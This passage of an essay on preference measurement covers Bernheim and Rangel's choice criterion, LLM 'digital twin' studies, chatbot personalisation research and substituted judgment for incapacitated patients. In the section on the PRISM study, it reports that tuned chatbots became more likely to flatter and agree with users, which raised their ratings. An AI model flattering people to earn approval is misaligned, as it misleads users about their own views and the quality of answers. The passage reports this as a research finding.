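| Choosing with A first; choosing with B first; pricing | 58.3% | A |

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) discuss what they call a preponderance criterion, which follows a person's usual choice and disregards the exceptions. They argue that we can't find the usual choice simply by counting situations, because anyone can add variations of the same situation to the count.

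We could instead weight each procedure by how often the person faces it. The engineer probably chooses between things many times a day and seldom names a price, so this would favour job A. How often she does each is at least a fact about her, but it doesn't follow that the more frequent one should decide what she prefers. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a person may decide best in a rare situation. For example, she may usually misunderstand her options and grasp them only when she sees the information in an unusual format.

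Weighting procedures by their accuracy won't work either, since an accurate procedure is one that matches a preference the person already has. If we knew that preference, we wouldn't need an average. The engineer could set the weights herself by saying that she trusts her choices more than her prices, but that answer might also depend on how we asked.

Once someone has chosen the weights, the resulting percentage is a true statement about the engineer, but no fact about her determines which weights are right.

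### Rankings that hold however we ask

Bernheim and Rangel avoid weights by using only the rankings on which a person's choices never conflict. They describe each choice situation by a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of available options, and *d* is the *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that someone judging what is good for her would treat as irrelevant. The order of the options on a page is one example, and a random number she has just seen is another. *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation, and *G* is the collection of situations that count. They then define unambiguous choice:

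*x* P∗ *y* if and only if, for every (*X*, *d*) in *G* such that *X* contains both *x* and *y*, *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*).

A person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. She doesn't have to choose *x* every time, because she may like a third option better than both.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest telling the options apart from the ancillary conditions by asking what would change if someone else made the decision. If the engineer's sister picked a job for her, the salary, work and commute would be the same, so these are features of the jobs. Whether the engineer saw A or B first on the page affects only how she decides, so it belongs to *d*. They accept that analysts may classify less obvious cases differently.

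Unambiguous choices can never form a circle, provided the person would choose something from any finite set of options. Suppose she unambiguously chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. If we offered her all three, she could not choose any of them, because she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, *z* when *y* is available, or *x* when *z* is available. The absence of circles protects anyone who acts on unambiguous choices from being used as a money pump.

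Unambiguous choices need not be transitive, however. Suppose a person offered two options at a time chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, but chooses *x* when offered all three. She unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, but not *x* over *z*, because she chooses *z* when only *x* and *z* are available. Counting only her choices between two options would rank *x*, *y* and *z* in a circle.

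The definition leaves many pairs of options unranked. If a person sometimes chooses *x* when *y* is available and sometimes *y* when *x* is available, she doesn't unambiguously choose either over the other. Bernheim and Rangel advise us "to live with whatever ambiguity remains."

Taken literally, their definition doesn't rank the engineer's two jobs. When asked to choose, she picks each job some of the time, so she doesn't unambiguously choose either. Pricing doesn't strictly count, because she names a sum for each job without choosing between them. We can adapt the definition to include pricing and say that someone has a *procedure-robust preference* if they favour the same option more than half the time under every elicitation procedure we consider legitimate. The engineer still has no such preference between A and B.

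She might have one if the salaries were different. Leaving noise aside, suppose the more interesting work is worth between $3,000 and $8,000 a year to her, depending on how we ask. If B paid only $2,000 more, she would favour A under every procedure, and if it paid $10,000 more, she would favour B. The actual difference is $5,000, which falls inside the range, so her ranking depends on the procedure. Bernheim and Rangel treat coherent arbitrariness in much the same way. In their model, an anchor changes how much weight a person gives to one of two goods. She unambiguously chooses one bundle over another only if it is better for her at both the lowest and the highest weight.

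A robust preference also makes the weights in the averages irrelevant. If she favours A more than half the time under every procedure, the average favours A whatever the weights.

Someone still has to decide which procedures are legitimate. Adding situations to *G* can remove unambiguous choices but never create new ones for pairs it already covers, so a researcher who counts every conceivable way of asking may find very few rankings, while one who counts a single procedure may find many. Excluding a procedure amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The engineer robustly prefers A if we exclude pricing and B if we exclude choosing.

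Bernheim and Rangel do offer a principled reason to exclude some choices, which is that the person misperceived her options. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know traffic comes from the right. Their decision to step out is a poor guide to what they want because they haven't noticed the approaching car. Similarly, if the engineer had misread job B's salary when she priced it, we should ignore that price. But if she understood both offers under both procedures, this rule gives no reason to exclude the result of either procedure.

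Gaps in a ranking can also come from ignorance. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with all the models that might represent a person's preferences and discard those that contradict what she has said. She *necessarily* prefers one option to another if every remaining model ranks the first higher. Suppose the engineer says that, of two jobs in Leeds with the same salary, she would rather have the one with longer holidays than the one with a shorter commute. If we assume that features the jobs share don't affect how she ranks them, she would make the same choice between two such jobs in York. We still don't know how she would trade holidays against salary, but we might find out by asking her another question. For jobs A and B, we already know her rates under both procedures, and there is still no robust preference. It would be appropriate for a predictor to output "don't know"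 about the trade-off between holidays and salary, but misleading for it to do so about A and B.

The meaning of a robust preference also depends on why we are interested in choices. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices can guide an adviser simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. A predictor that correctly identifies an unambiguous choice is therefore right about a pattern in what a person would choose, whether or not a ranking in her mind explains that pattern.

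### What she would prefer on reflection

A robust preference comes from the engineer's answers, so those answers cannot be mistaken about it under every procedure. They could all be mistaken about her *informed and reflective preference*, which is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and thought carefully about them. Claims about what an unconscious patient would have decided are often about this kind of preference.

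Behavioural economists often appeal to the preferences people would have under ideal conditions. Infante and colleagues quote Sunstein and Thaler, who compare people's actual decisions with those they would have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover such preferences from flawed choices *preference purification*.

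Infante and colleagues accept that it sometimes makes sense to call a choice a mistake. If two energy suppliers offer the same product and a customer picks the more expensive one because she misread a complicated tariff, we can reasonably say she made a mistake, since we can assume she would rather pay less. But we have no comparable way of ranking an interesting job against a better-paid one.

They object that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, someone with perfectly consistent preferences trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. If we could remove the distortions, we would find out what the inner agent wants. But economists who use this picture don't explain how the agent's mind works or why it should have consistent preferences.

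Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has flawless reasoning, attention and self-control, and all the information anyone has published. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may have no way to calculate how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth. If his reasons don't settle the question, he can take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning.

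If we insisted that a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up where his reasons didn't settle the order, and there is little sense in which Joe had that ranking all along. Similarly, a perfectly clear-headed version of the engineer who knew what every day in each job was like and everything that $5,000 could buy might still favour A when choosing and B when pricing.

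Reflection is also a procedure in its own right. The statistician Leonard Savage had this experience with two problems devised by Maurice Allais:

- in the first, a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- in the second, a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000

Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first problem and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Together, these choices contradicted his theory of rational choice. He then imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each problem, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so only the other 11 mattered. For those 11, both problems offered the same choice between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000,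 so he changed his answer to the second problem and felt he had corrected an error.

According to Infante and colleagues, Savage added a third question and, because he felt surer of his answer to it, changed one of his earlier answers to fit. They see nothing wrong with that, but no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. A person who felt surest about her answer to the second problem could have changed her answer to the first.

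Bernheim and Rangel make a similar point about asking people to choose between their own conflicting choices. This adds another choice situation to the set, and giving the new one special authority is arbitrary. We could ask the person whether her later choice should overrule her earlier one, but then we would have to ask whether that answer should count, and so on.

Suppose the engineer spends a weekend thinking about her two offers. She ends up favouring A with probability 0.60 if she starts by picturing a typical day at work, and 0.45 if she starts with her household budget. She is informed and reflective either way, so "what she would prefer on reflection" doesn't yet identify a single preference.

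Defenders of informed preferences have replied to the objection about the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* (2023) describes Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but sometimes goes on one and regrets it immediately. Hausman argues that her concern, knowledge and regret are enough to show that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, so we don't have to suppose that there is a perfect reasoner inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that the example makes sense only if we assume an inner agent.

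*The econ within or the econ above* tries to break this deadlock by defining purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes met the requirements of rationality, such as having no contradictory beliefs or intransitive preferences. The definition concerns how her attitudes relate to one another, so it doesn't require a special process in her mind that produces rational preferences.

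This is a good answer to the charge that purified preferences need an inner agent, but it only sometimes settles which option a person prefers. If the engineer has regretted every job she took for the money and has told her friends for years that she wants more interesting work, those attitudes already favour A. If her attitudes are evenly divided, consistency requires her to stop favouring A in one procedure and B in the other, but it doesn't determine which preference she should give up. Infante and colleagues note that Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking.

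Another reply is to require less than perfect rationality. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories that appeal to actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed version against several objections, including the one about inner rational agents. Missing information can make an answer mistaken. Suppose job A's employer is about to close the office where the engineer would work. A predictor with that news could be right that she would turn A down if she knew, whatever she says now. The prediction would be true because of how she would respond to the news, which doesn't require an inner agent. But even with all the relevant facts, she may give different answers when choosing and when pricing.

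An informed and reflective preference is easiest to defend when every reasonable way of informing the person and letting her think leads to the same ranking. The preference is then also robust, since it stays the same across the procedures that count, which here include different ways of reflecting.

For other cases, Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach called *regularisation*. An economist mapping unemployment may need to give every job seeker a single home address, although some have two homes and others have none. The economist has to make some arbitrary decisions to fit people into the model, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where they truly live. Similarly, an adviser could weight the engineer's choices and prices equally and record that she favours job A by 52.5% to 47.5%. He could use that figure in his calculations as long as he didn't tell her he had found out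 which job she really wanted.

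## Whether an algorithm can know a preference better than the person does

Suppose the engineer signs up for a careers app, and the company behind it advertises that its algorithm knows what people want better than they do. The company could mean several things:

- The *forecasting claim* is that the algorithm predicts her next answer more accurately than she does.
- The *explanation claim* is that it identifies what drives her answers more accurately than she can report.
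- The *verdict claim* is that it knows which job she prefers when her answers conflict.

The forecasting claim requires only a procedure-relative preference. If the engineer picks job A in 70% of choices but expects to pick it 90% of the time, an algorithm that predicts 70% is more accurate than she is. This is true whether she remembers a ranking each time or constructs one.

The explanation claim depends on a fact about causes, such as that questions about money make her give salary more weight. That fact can hold even if her preference is constructed. Construction may even leave more for an algorithm to discover, because the wording and response format influence a constructed answer, and she may not notice either.

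The verdict claim also requires a preference that her answer could get wrong. If choosing and pricing are both legitimate, she has no preference between the jobs that holds under both procedures. She might still have a stored ranking, or there might be one job she would favour however she informed herself and reflected. In either case, the algorithm could be right and her answer wrong. If she has neither, the algorithm can know both of her rates exactly and still have no preference to report. The forecasting and explanation claims therefore hold even if her preferences are constructed, but the verdict claim fails if she has no preference beyond her answers.

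### Better than the person, or better than a repeat

A fair test of the forecasting claim needs the person's own forecast. Chen and colleagues had such forecasts in the MovieLens study, and the members' forecasts were at least as accurate as those of every recommender. Much of the useful information the recommenders used was also not specific to the member. A film's average rating among all members put 62% of pairs in the order the member later gave them, compared with 56% for the site's personalised predictions.

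Studies of *digital twins*, programs that answer questions as a particular person would, usually make a different comparison. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to ask 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model with instructions to imitate that person. The people and their twins answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, and the people answered them again two weeks later.

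The twins matched people's first answers 68.85% of the time, and people matched their own first answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other to get what they call *normalised accuracy*:

0.6885 / 0.8125 = 0.85

The twin's accuracy is divided by the rate at which the person repeats her own answers, because people's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict them. A score of 1 would mean that the twin matches her answers as often as she does. Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, so the interviews added 0.14.

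Nobody asked the participants to forecast their own later answers, so the 0.85 does not compare the twins with people's knowledge of themselves. A repeated answer is also a weaker benchmark than it seems. The engineer picks job A 70% of the time, so two of her choices match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A predictor that always outputs A is right 70% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 0.70 / 0.58 = 1.21. That score seems to show that the predictor knows her preference better than she does, but she could be right just as often by naming the job she usually picks.

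Normalised accuracy is most misleading where people have no opinion. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question at random will repeat her answer half the time when asked again. A coin also matches her answer half the time, so its normalised accuracy is a perfect 1. People answering the General Social Survey were far from this extreme, repeating about four answers in five.

Dividing by consistency treats a change of answer as noise, as the random-utility view does. But the person may have changed her mind during the two weeks, or constructed each answer from what was salient on the day. The calculation gives 0.85 in all of these cases, so we can't use it to decide between them. The questionnaire was also the same both times, so if its wording pushed her towards one answer, the effect would count as her consistency, and a twin that had learned to copy it would get credit for knowing her.

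The study by Park and colleagues does have one strength here: its interviews questioned people in a different way than the survey did. The twins' success shows that how people talk about their lives helps predict how they fill in a questionnaire. In a later version of the paper, which used the model Claude Opus 5.5, they estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and give a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The twin's answers therefore partly repeat what the person has already said about herself.

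The later version also shows that hours of interviews and surveys didn't help the twins predict what a particular person would do in five economic games. The participants played for real money and decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Guessing the group's average for every player gave an error of 0.28, and using each player's own earlier decisions as the prediction gave an error of 0.21.

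### Right about people, wrong about the person

Several newer studies use a dataset called Twin-2K-500. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), it covers 2,058 Americans who completed personality tests, reasoning problems, economic questions and a pricing study over four waves. Digital twins built from these answers predict about 72% of a person's other answers correctly, or 88% after dividing by the rate at which she gives the same answers when asked again.

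Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six language models on this dataset and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. But within a single question, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they simulated. Most correlations were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

High accuracy and low correlation are compatible because people often agree. If 80% of people prefer one of two products, a program that outputs that product for everyone is right 80% of the time but can't identify who belongs to the other 20%. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would not change the average. When they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the same dataset, they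 found that twins can reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differ from the average. That may be enough for a company that wants to know how many people will buy a product, but an algorithm can know one person's preference better than she does only if it has information about how she differs from the others.

The twins also often failed to reproduce the effects that led psychologists to the constructed-preference thesis. Of 16 effects that appeared among the human participants, the models reproduced between 5 and 11. When Zhang and Ma gave the twins an anchor and asked about the number of African countries, three of the models correctly answered 54 in at least 93% of cases. None of the DeepSeek models reproduced the framing effect, since their twins were equally cautious whether the question described gains or losses.

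The twin's steady answers across frames don't by themselves show what the person prefers, though a supporter of the verdict claim might say they could be her real preference with the distortion removed. A language model that has learned the textbook answer to a framing problem will give that answer on behalf of anyone. The answer fails as a forecast, and we would need separate evidence about the person before treating it as her preference.

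### Training on choices and scoring on prices

When researchers train and score a predictor on answers from one procedure, they can't tell whether it has learned anything beyond how people respond to that procedure. Scoring it on answers from a different procedure would help. For example, researchers could ask the same people to choose between pairs of options and, separately, to price each option. They would train the predictor on the choices alone, have it rank the options in new pairs, and check those rankings against the prices.

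A predictor's score should be compared with a baseline. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment with bets, choices and prices disagreed in about 46% of cases, so even a perfect forecast of the choices would have put the prices in the right order only 54% of the time. A rule that always predicted a higher price for the long shot, regardless of the student, would have been right 88% of the time. A predictor's score is evidence of information about individuals only if it beats a rule of that kind. It would also help to know how well each person's choices predict her prices.

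If the predictor passed, it would have found something about individuals that both procedures draw on. Such a thing probably exists, since O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that people's choices and valuations agree a good deal. If it failed, it might just be a poor predictor. Even a pass would not support the verdict claim for people who reverse. An algorithm that adjusted for the procedure might forecast both of their answers and explain why they differ, but it would not show which answer is their preference.

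Studies of digital twins seldom claim that an algorithm knows a person's preferences better than the person does. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a demanding test on the pricing questions in Twin-2K-500, with people and products the system had not seen. The paper does not claim that the results extend to other task formats.

### The same people, two years later

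The nearest thing to a cross-procedure test comes from Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. Two years after people had rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset, the researchers brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, and had them talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which:

- a generic model
- the same model tuned on the pooled ratings of everyone in PRISM
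- a model tuned on those ratings together with a learned code for each person, which adapts its replies to her own past ratings
- a model that received a written description of the person, from either her demographic details or a summary of her earlier answers

The training data consisted of ratings, but participants now expressed their preferences in several ways. They picked a favourite from the four opening replies. After longer conversations, they ranked and rated the models and said the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

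Participants picked the personally tuned model's opening reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the described-user model's 17.7%. On average, both tuned models also beat the generic one under every other procedure that asked people directly: rankings, ratings and the amounts they would pay.

Personal tuning had a much smaller advantage over pooled tuning, at 1.46 points on the 100-point scale and 10 cents a week in willingness to pay. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only for ratings, the procedure that had produced the training data. The other differences were in the same direction, and two narrowly missed significance, so this is not evidence that personal tuning helps only with ratings. But we might have expected a larger gain if the algorithm had found something important about each person.

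A preference that carries over from one procedure to another may also be one that people would not endorse on reflection. The tuned models wrote longer replies, and each extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds of a participant choosing it by 1.57. Tuning also made the models more likely to flatter and agree with people, which raised ratings even after the researchers adjusted for length. The personally tuned model still beat the generic one after that adjustment, so length was not its only advantage.

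Kirk and colleagues also tested people's consistency by comparing the ranking implied by each participant's ratings with the ranking she gave for the same conversations. The favourite was the same 68.8% of the time. They then had GPT-4o play each participant, using her profile and the transcripts of her conversations. It named her favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but over the whole group its rankings matched people's almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). In this study, a person's own answer under one procedure predicted her answer under another much better than the simulation did, though imperfectly.

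### What people ask for and what they reward

The original PRISM data also allow a test of the explanation claim. Before seeing any replies, participants rated how much they cared about seven chatbot qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these stated priorities with the ratings that 1,396 of the participants then gave to 29,347 replies.

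The strongest influence they found was length, which the survey had not mentioned. Among replies to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings also raised scores, and refusals lowered them. An algorithm can detect such patterns from the ratings without asking anyone to explain them.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used simple features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factual content. People who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give more weight to the matching feature. But they gave somewhat higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. Most of the text features had little connection with what readers perceived, so the first result is weak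 evidence that people don't know what they want.

People's unprompted comments about length were also informative, since those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings of other conversations, including later ones. The survey had never asked about length, so the algorithm's discovery doesn't show that people would have got it wrong if asked.

Information about individuals did little to improve the forecasts. A model that ignored individual differences put 65.8% of pairs of replies in the right order. The most useful personal information, from the written comments, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11 points. Neither people's stated priorities nor weights learned from each person's other ratings gave a detectable improvement.

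The researchers' statistical model suggests that people differ in lasting ways, especially in how much they reward length. But most participants had only about six conversations, and when the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of them, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.02). Simulated participants who differed by the estimated amounts produced similarly low correlations, so this result doesn't rule out lasting differences. In this case there may well be a fact about each person that the algorithm has too little data to find.

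### Making up one's mind

These comparisons treat a person as an observer of herself, who competes with the algorithm to predict or explain the same behaviour. The philosopher Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that this leaves out what is special about her position. People normally have *first-person authority*, meaning we take their word about their own beliefs and intentions in a way we don't take anyone else's. On Moran's account, this authority comes from their ability to make up their minds, not from a better view of facts hidden inside them.

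If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you usually look at the sky rather than search your memory for a belief, and your conclusion about the weather settles what you believe. Similarly, when a friend asks the engineer which job she prefers, she can think about the work, the salary and the commute. If she concludes that the more interesting work is worth giving up $5,000, she has formed a ranking that did not exist last week.

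Moran takes an example from Sartre of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can study his resolution as an outsider would, by asking how strong it is and how often he has relapsed. But he can't settle whether to keep the resolution from that evidence, because the decision is up to him. Similarly, the engineer can accept the app's forecast that she will probably choose job A and still have to decide whether to take it. If she adopts the forecast as her answer without considering the jobs, she is using a prediction about herself in place of a decision.

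This kind of authority is most useful where the no-fact argument applies. If nothing yet settles which job she prefers, the algorithm can't detect a preference, but she can form one by deciding. The algorithm may foresee her decision, but it can't make it for her. Once she decides, her decision becomes a stored ranking, and a later prediction of it can be right or wrong.

On Moran's account, this authority applies to attitudes that respond to reasons, not to appetites such as hunger. She also can't make a pillow comfortable by deciding that it is. And a decision has to last long enough to guide what she does. If she announces on Sunday that she prefers A, but by Monday she again favours A when choosing and B when pricing, she hasn't settled the matter. An algorithm that had seen her do this before might have known better than she did that the decision wouldn't last.

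One objection to trusting people about their preferences is that they are often wrong about the reasons for them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgements. They explain themselves using plausible theories about what should have influenced them, so they are right only when the theories are. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it mattered. Kirk and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they placed their four chatbots in random order on the screen. People ranked the one on the far right first 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. People will even explain choices they did not make.

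Moran's account gives people authority over what they prefer, not over what caused them to prefer it. A shopper can be wrong that the knit attracted her to a pair of stockings and still have decided to buy that pair. Nisbett and Wilson's findings therefore support the explanation claim but not the verdict claim.

This reply is not quite enough, because on Moran's account she makes up her mind by considering reasons. If the position of the stockings determined her choice, the reasons she gave may have had no influence on it. The answer then depends on how she responds when she learns this. If she sees that the pairs are identical and stops caring which one she gets, her preference was open to reasons. If she still wants the pair on the right and can't say why, her preference is more like an appetite, and an observer could understand it better than she does.

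An algorithm's explanations could therefore help the engineer decide. If the algorithm showed her that she favours whichever job she reads about first, she could allow for that and think again. Her new conclusion would still depend partly on how she thought about it, but that would not make it a mistake, since there may be no earlier preference for it to match. Her choice could still turn out badly, because she has authority over which job she prefers but not over how much she will enjoy it. People who already do the work may be better able to predict that.

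## Predicting for a patient who can no longer be asked

The engineer can settle which job she prefers by making up her mind, but a patient in a coma can't decide whether to stay on a ventilator. Someone else, called a *surrogate*, has to decide for him. Under the *substituted judgment standard*, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made if he had been competent, meaning able to understand and weigh the options.

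*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) compares substituted judgment with two other rules for surrogates. One is to do whatever best protects the patient's welfare, and the other is to carry out a decision the patient made in advance, for example in a living will. Few people leave such instructions, so surrogates often turn to substituted judgment.

The idea comes from nineteenth-century law. Courts let relatives have part of a "lunatic's" surplus income if he would have given it to them when sane. Later, courts also applied the rule to people who had never been competent. Broström notes that there could be no evidence of what such a person would have decided, beyond what any reasonable person would decide. A smaller version of the same gap can appear after a long and competent life. A man of 74 may never have considered whether he would want a feeding tube after a stroke. If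 so, he formed no preference about it, and he can't construct one now.

Nobody can check a prediction about him either. In the MovieLens study, members later rated the films, but an unconscious patient gives no later answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that even if he recovered, his answer would not settle whether the prediction was right, because his illness may have changed what he would say.

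### Which patient to imagine

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, criticize the standard as "indeterminate in content", whereas most critics worry that surrogates lack evidence. The words "if he had been competent" don't specify how competent the imagined patient is, what he knows, what mood he is in or what is going on around him. Broström's thesis describes several ways to fill in these details. The surrogate could imagine the patient as he was when last competent, or at his most competent. She could also ask what someone with his general character would do, or what he would decide if he were well informed and had thought carefully.

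Suppose Martin, a retired carpenter, has had a severe stroke. With a ventilator and feeding tube he would probably live, but never speak again. He never discussed such treatment with anyone. At 55 he chose a risky back operation and told his family he would put up with anything to have more years with them. After his wife died two years ago, he was low but still competent to make his own decisions. Last month he turned down a heart operation and told his doctor he had had enough.

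Martin's daughter has to decide for him. If she imagines him as he was last month, he refuses the ventilator. If she imagines him at 55, he accepts it. She has a good reason to choose either version, since the first follows his most recent outlook and the second avoids basing the decision on grief. Learning more about him may not help, because she could know what he would have said at both ages and still not know which answer to follow. Imagining him well informed may not help either, because he, like the engineer, might reach different conclusions depending on what he thought about first.

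If she settles on Martin as he was last month, she still has to imagine someone asking him, and the wording could matter. A doctor might tell him how many patients survive or how many die, and that difference changed many people's choices in the study of lung cancer treatments. A full specification of what she is predicting would therefore have to include how he is asked. Even then, Martin might have refused in only 60% of such conversations, in which case there would be a fact about that probability but no single decision that he "would have made".

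The standard gives a clear answer when every reasonable specification leads to the same decision. If Martin had refused the ventilator both at 55 and last month, however the doctor put the question, his daughter would not need to decide which of his answers to follow.

### Objections to the standard

One objection is that if Martin were competent, he would not be lying unconscious on a ventilator, so he would have no reason to ask anyone to switch it off. Broström thinks a few clarifications should deal with this logical puzzle. For example, we can imagine a competent Martin deciding what should happen in the condition he is now in.

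A more common objection is that surrogates guess badly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which surrogates misjudged patients' preferences in a third to a half of cases. In a typical study, researchers ask a competent person whether she would want a certain treatment if she were in a certain condition, then ask a relative to predict her answer.

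Broström and Johansson argue in the thesis that such studies can't show that surrogates fail to meet the standard, because the studies measure people's actual preferences about an imagined illness, while the standard concerns what a patient would have preferred in a real one. They also think the patient should be imagined as well informed, thoughtful and free from undue pressure, which people filling in a questionnaire may not be. A surrogate might be better at predicting a relative's considered decision than at predicting his answers on a form. *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, a later article by Johansson and Broström (2014), considers three objections based on empirical research and concludes that none of them is a reason to abandon the standard.

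If we defend surrogates by saying that a mismatch with the person's own answer doesn't show they were wrong, we also can't treat a match as showing they were right. The same applies to algorithms that researchers test this way. A daughter who can't predict her father's answers to a questionnaire also gives us little reason to trust her prediction of what he would decide after careful thought.

Broström and Johansson reject the usual reason for following the standard, which is that it extends the patient's autonomy. They argue that the reasons for respecting a real choice, such as the value of choosing freely and being accountable for the result, don't apply to a choice that nobody made. Moran's account of first-person authority supports their view, since Martin has not made up his mind about the ventilator. Earp and colleagues, however, defend the link with autonomy.

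Broström and Johansson suggest that substituted judgment is a way of showing respect. When Martin's daughter tries to see the decision from his point of view, she treats him as someone whose outlook matters as much as her own. She has to care about getting the answer right, but she doesn't wrong him just by making a mistake. On this view, she also doesn't need a precise specification, as long as she avoids disrespectful ones. An algorithm could therefore give her useful information, but replacing her with a more accurate algorithm would defeat the purpose.

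The philosopher Brudney (2025) questions how much the patient's hypothetical answer should count. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) describes his comparison of two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for many years, while the other converted recently, is not particularly devout and has belonged to several other faiths. Brudney argues that the refusal should carry much more weight for the devout man. He considers how consistent a patient's values were with one another and over time, how far the patient affirmed them on reflection, and how committed the patient was to them.

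How we imagine the patient also matters more for the recent convert. If we imagine him as he was last month, he refuses the blood, but if we imagine him as he was for most of his life, he may accept it. Nearly every way of imagining the devout man leads to a refusal. Brudney's criteria would therefore tend to give the hypothetical answer most weight when it depends least on how we imagine the patient.

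Moore and colleagues note that even commentators who share Brudney's doubts are reluctant to give up on following a patient's values. They ask whether it might be worthwhile for families and doctors to struggle with the question together, even if they can't expect an accurate answer.

### How long end-of-life preferences last

A patient's past statements are a better guide if his preferences last. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* that policies promoting advance directives assume preferences last even when people's health changes. To assess that assumption, they systematically reviewed studies that followed patients over time. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences were stable. At that rate, even a perfect record of what patients want today would later be out of date for about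 three preferences in ten.

In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) followed frail older people in London who had recently been seriously unwell. At the start, 82 people with a median age of 84 rated the importance of six aims of care from 0 to 4. The researchers asked them again after 12 and 24 weeks. They counted a score of at least 3 as "important", and a rating as stable if it moved by no more than one point throughout.

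| Aim of care | Rated important at the start | Rating stable over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Extend life | 43% | 61% |
| Improve quality of life | 81% | 80% |
| Remain independent | 86% | 86% |
| Be comfortable | 89% | 86% |
| Support those close to them | 77% | 82% |
| Stay out of hospital | 82% | 81% |

Participants also said which aim mattered most to them. Of those who answered at least twice, 82% changed their top choice at least once. These choices suggest unstable preferences, even though the same people's ratings suggest fairly stable ones.

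The two results are compatible. Most people gave high ratings to five of the six aims, so a small shift could change which one came first while hardly affecting the ratings. But treatment decisions often require people to rank their aims. If a woman with pneumonia gives a 4 to both staying out of hospital and living longer, her doctor can't tell from her ratings whether to admit her.

People's ratings of extending life were less stable than their ratings of any other aim, and decisions about life support often depend on that aim. The ratings also clustered at the two ends of the scale, so people disagreed more about it and a predictor had more to get wrong.

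In interviews, 17 of the participants explained why their preferences had changed or stayed the same. Preferences tended to last when they fitted the person's values or long-term goals, and usually changed when people came to see their own health differently. This makes it hard to predict from old statements, because patients often lose capacity through an illness that would have changed how they saw their health. Participants were also unreliable judges of whether their preferences would last. Some expected stable preferences and then gave changing answers, while others expected a change that did not happen.

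Instability percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Etkind and colleagues ignored one-point changes in ratings, but a recent systematic review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, defines instability as any change during a study. By that definition, a longer study with more interviews will find more instability even if people change at the same rate.

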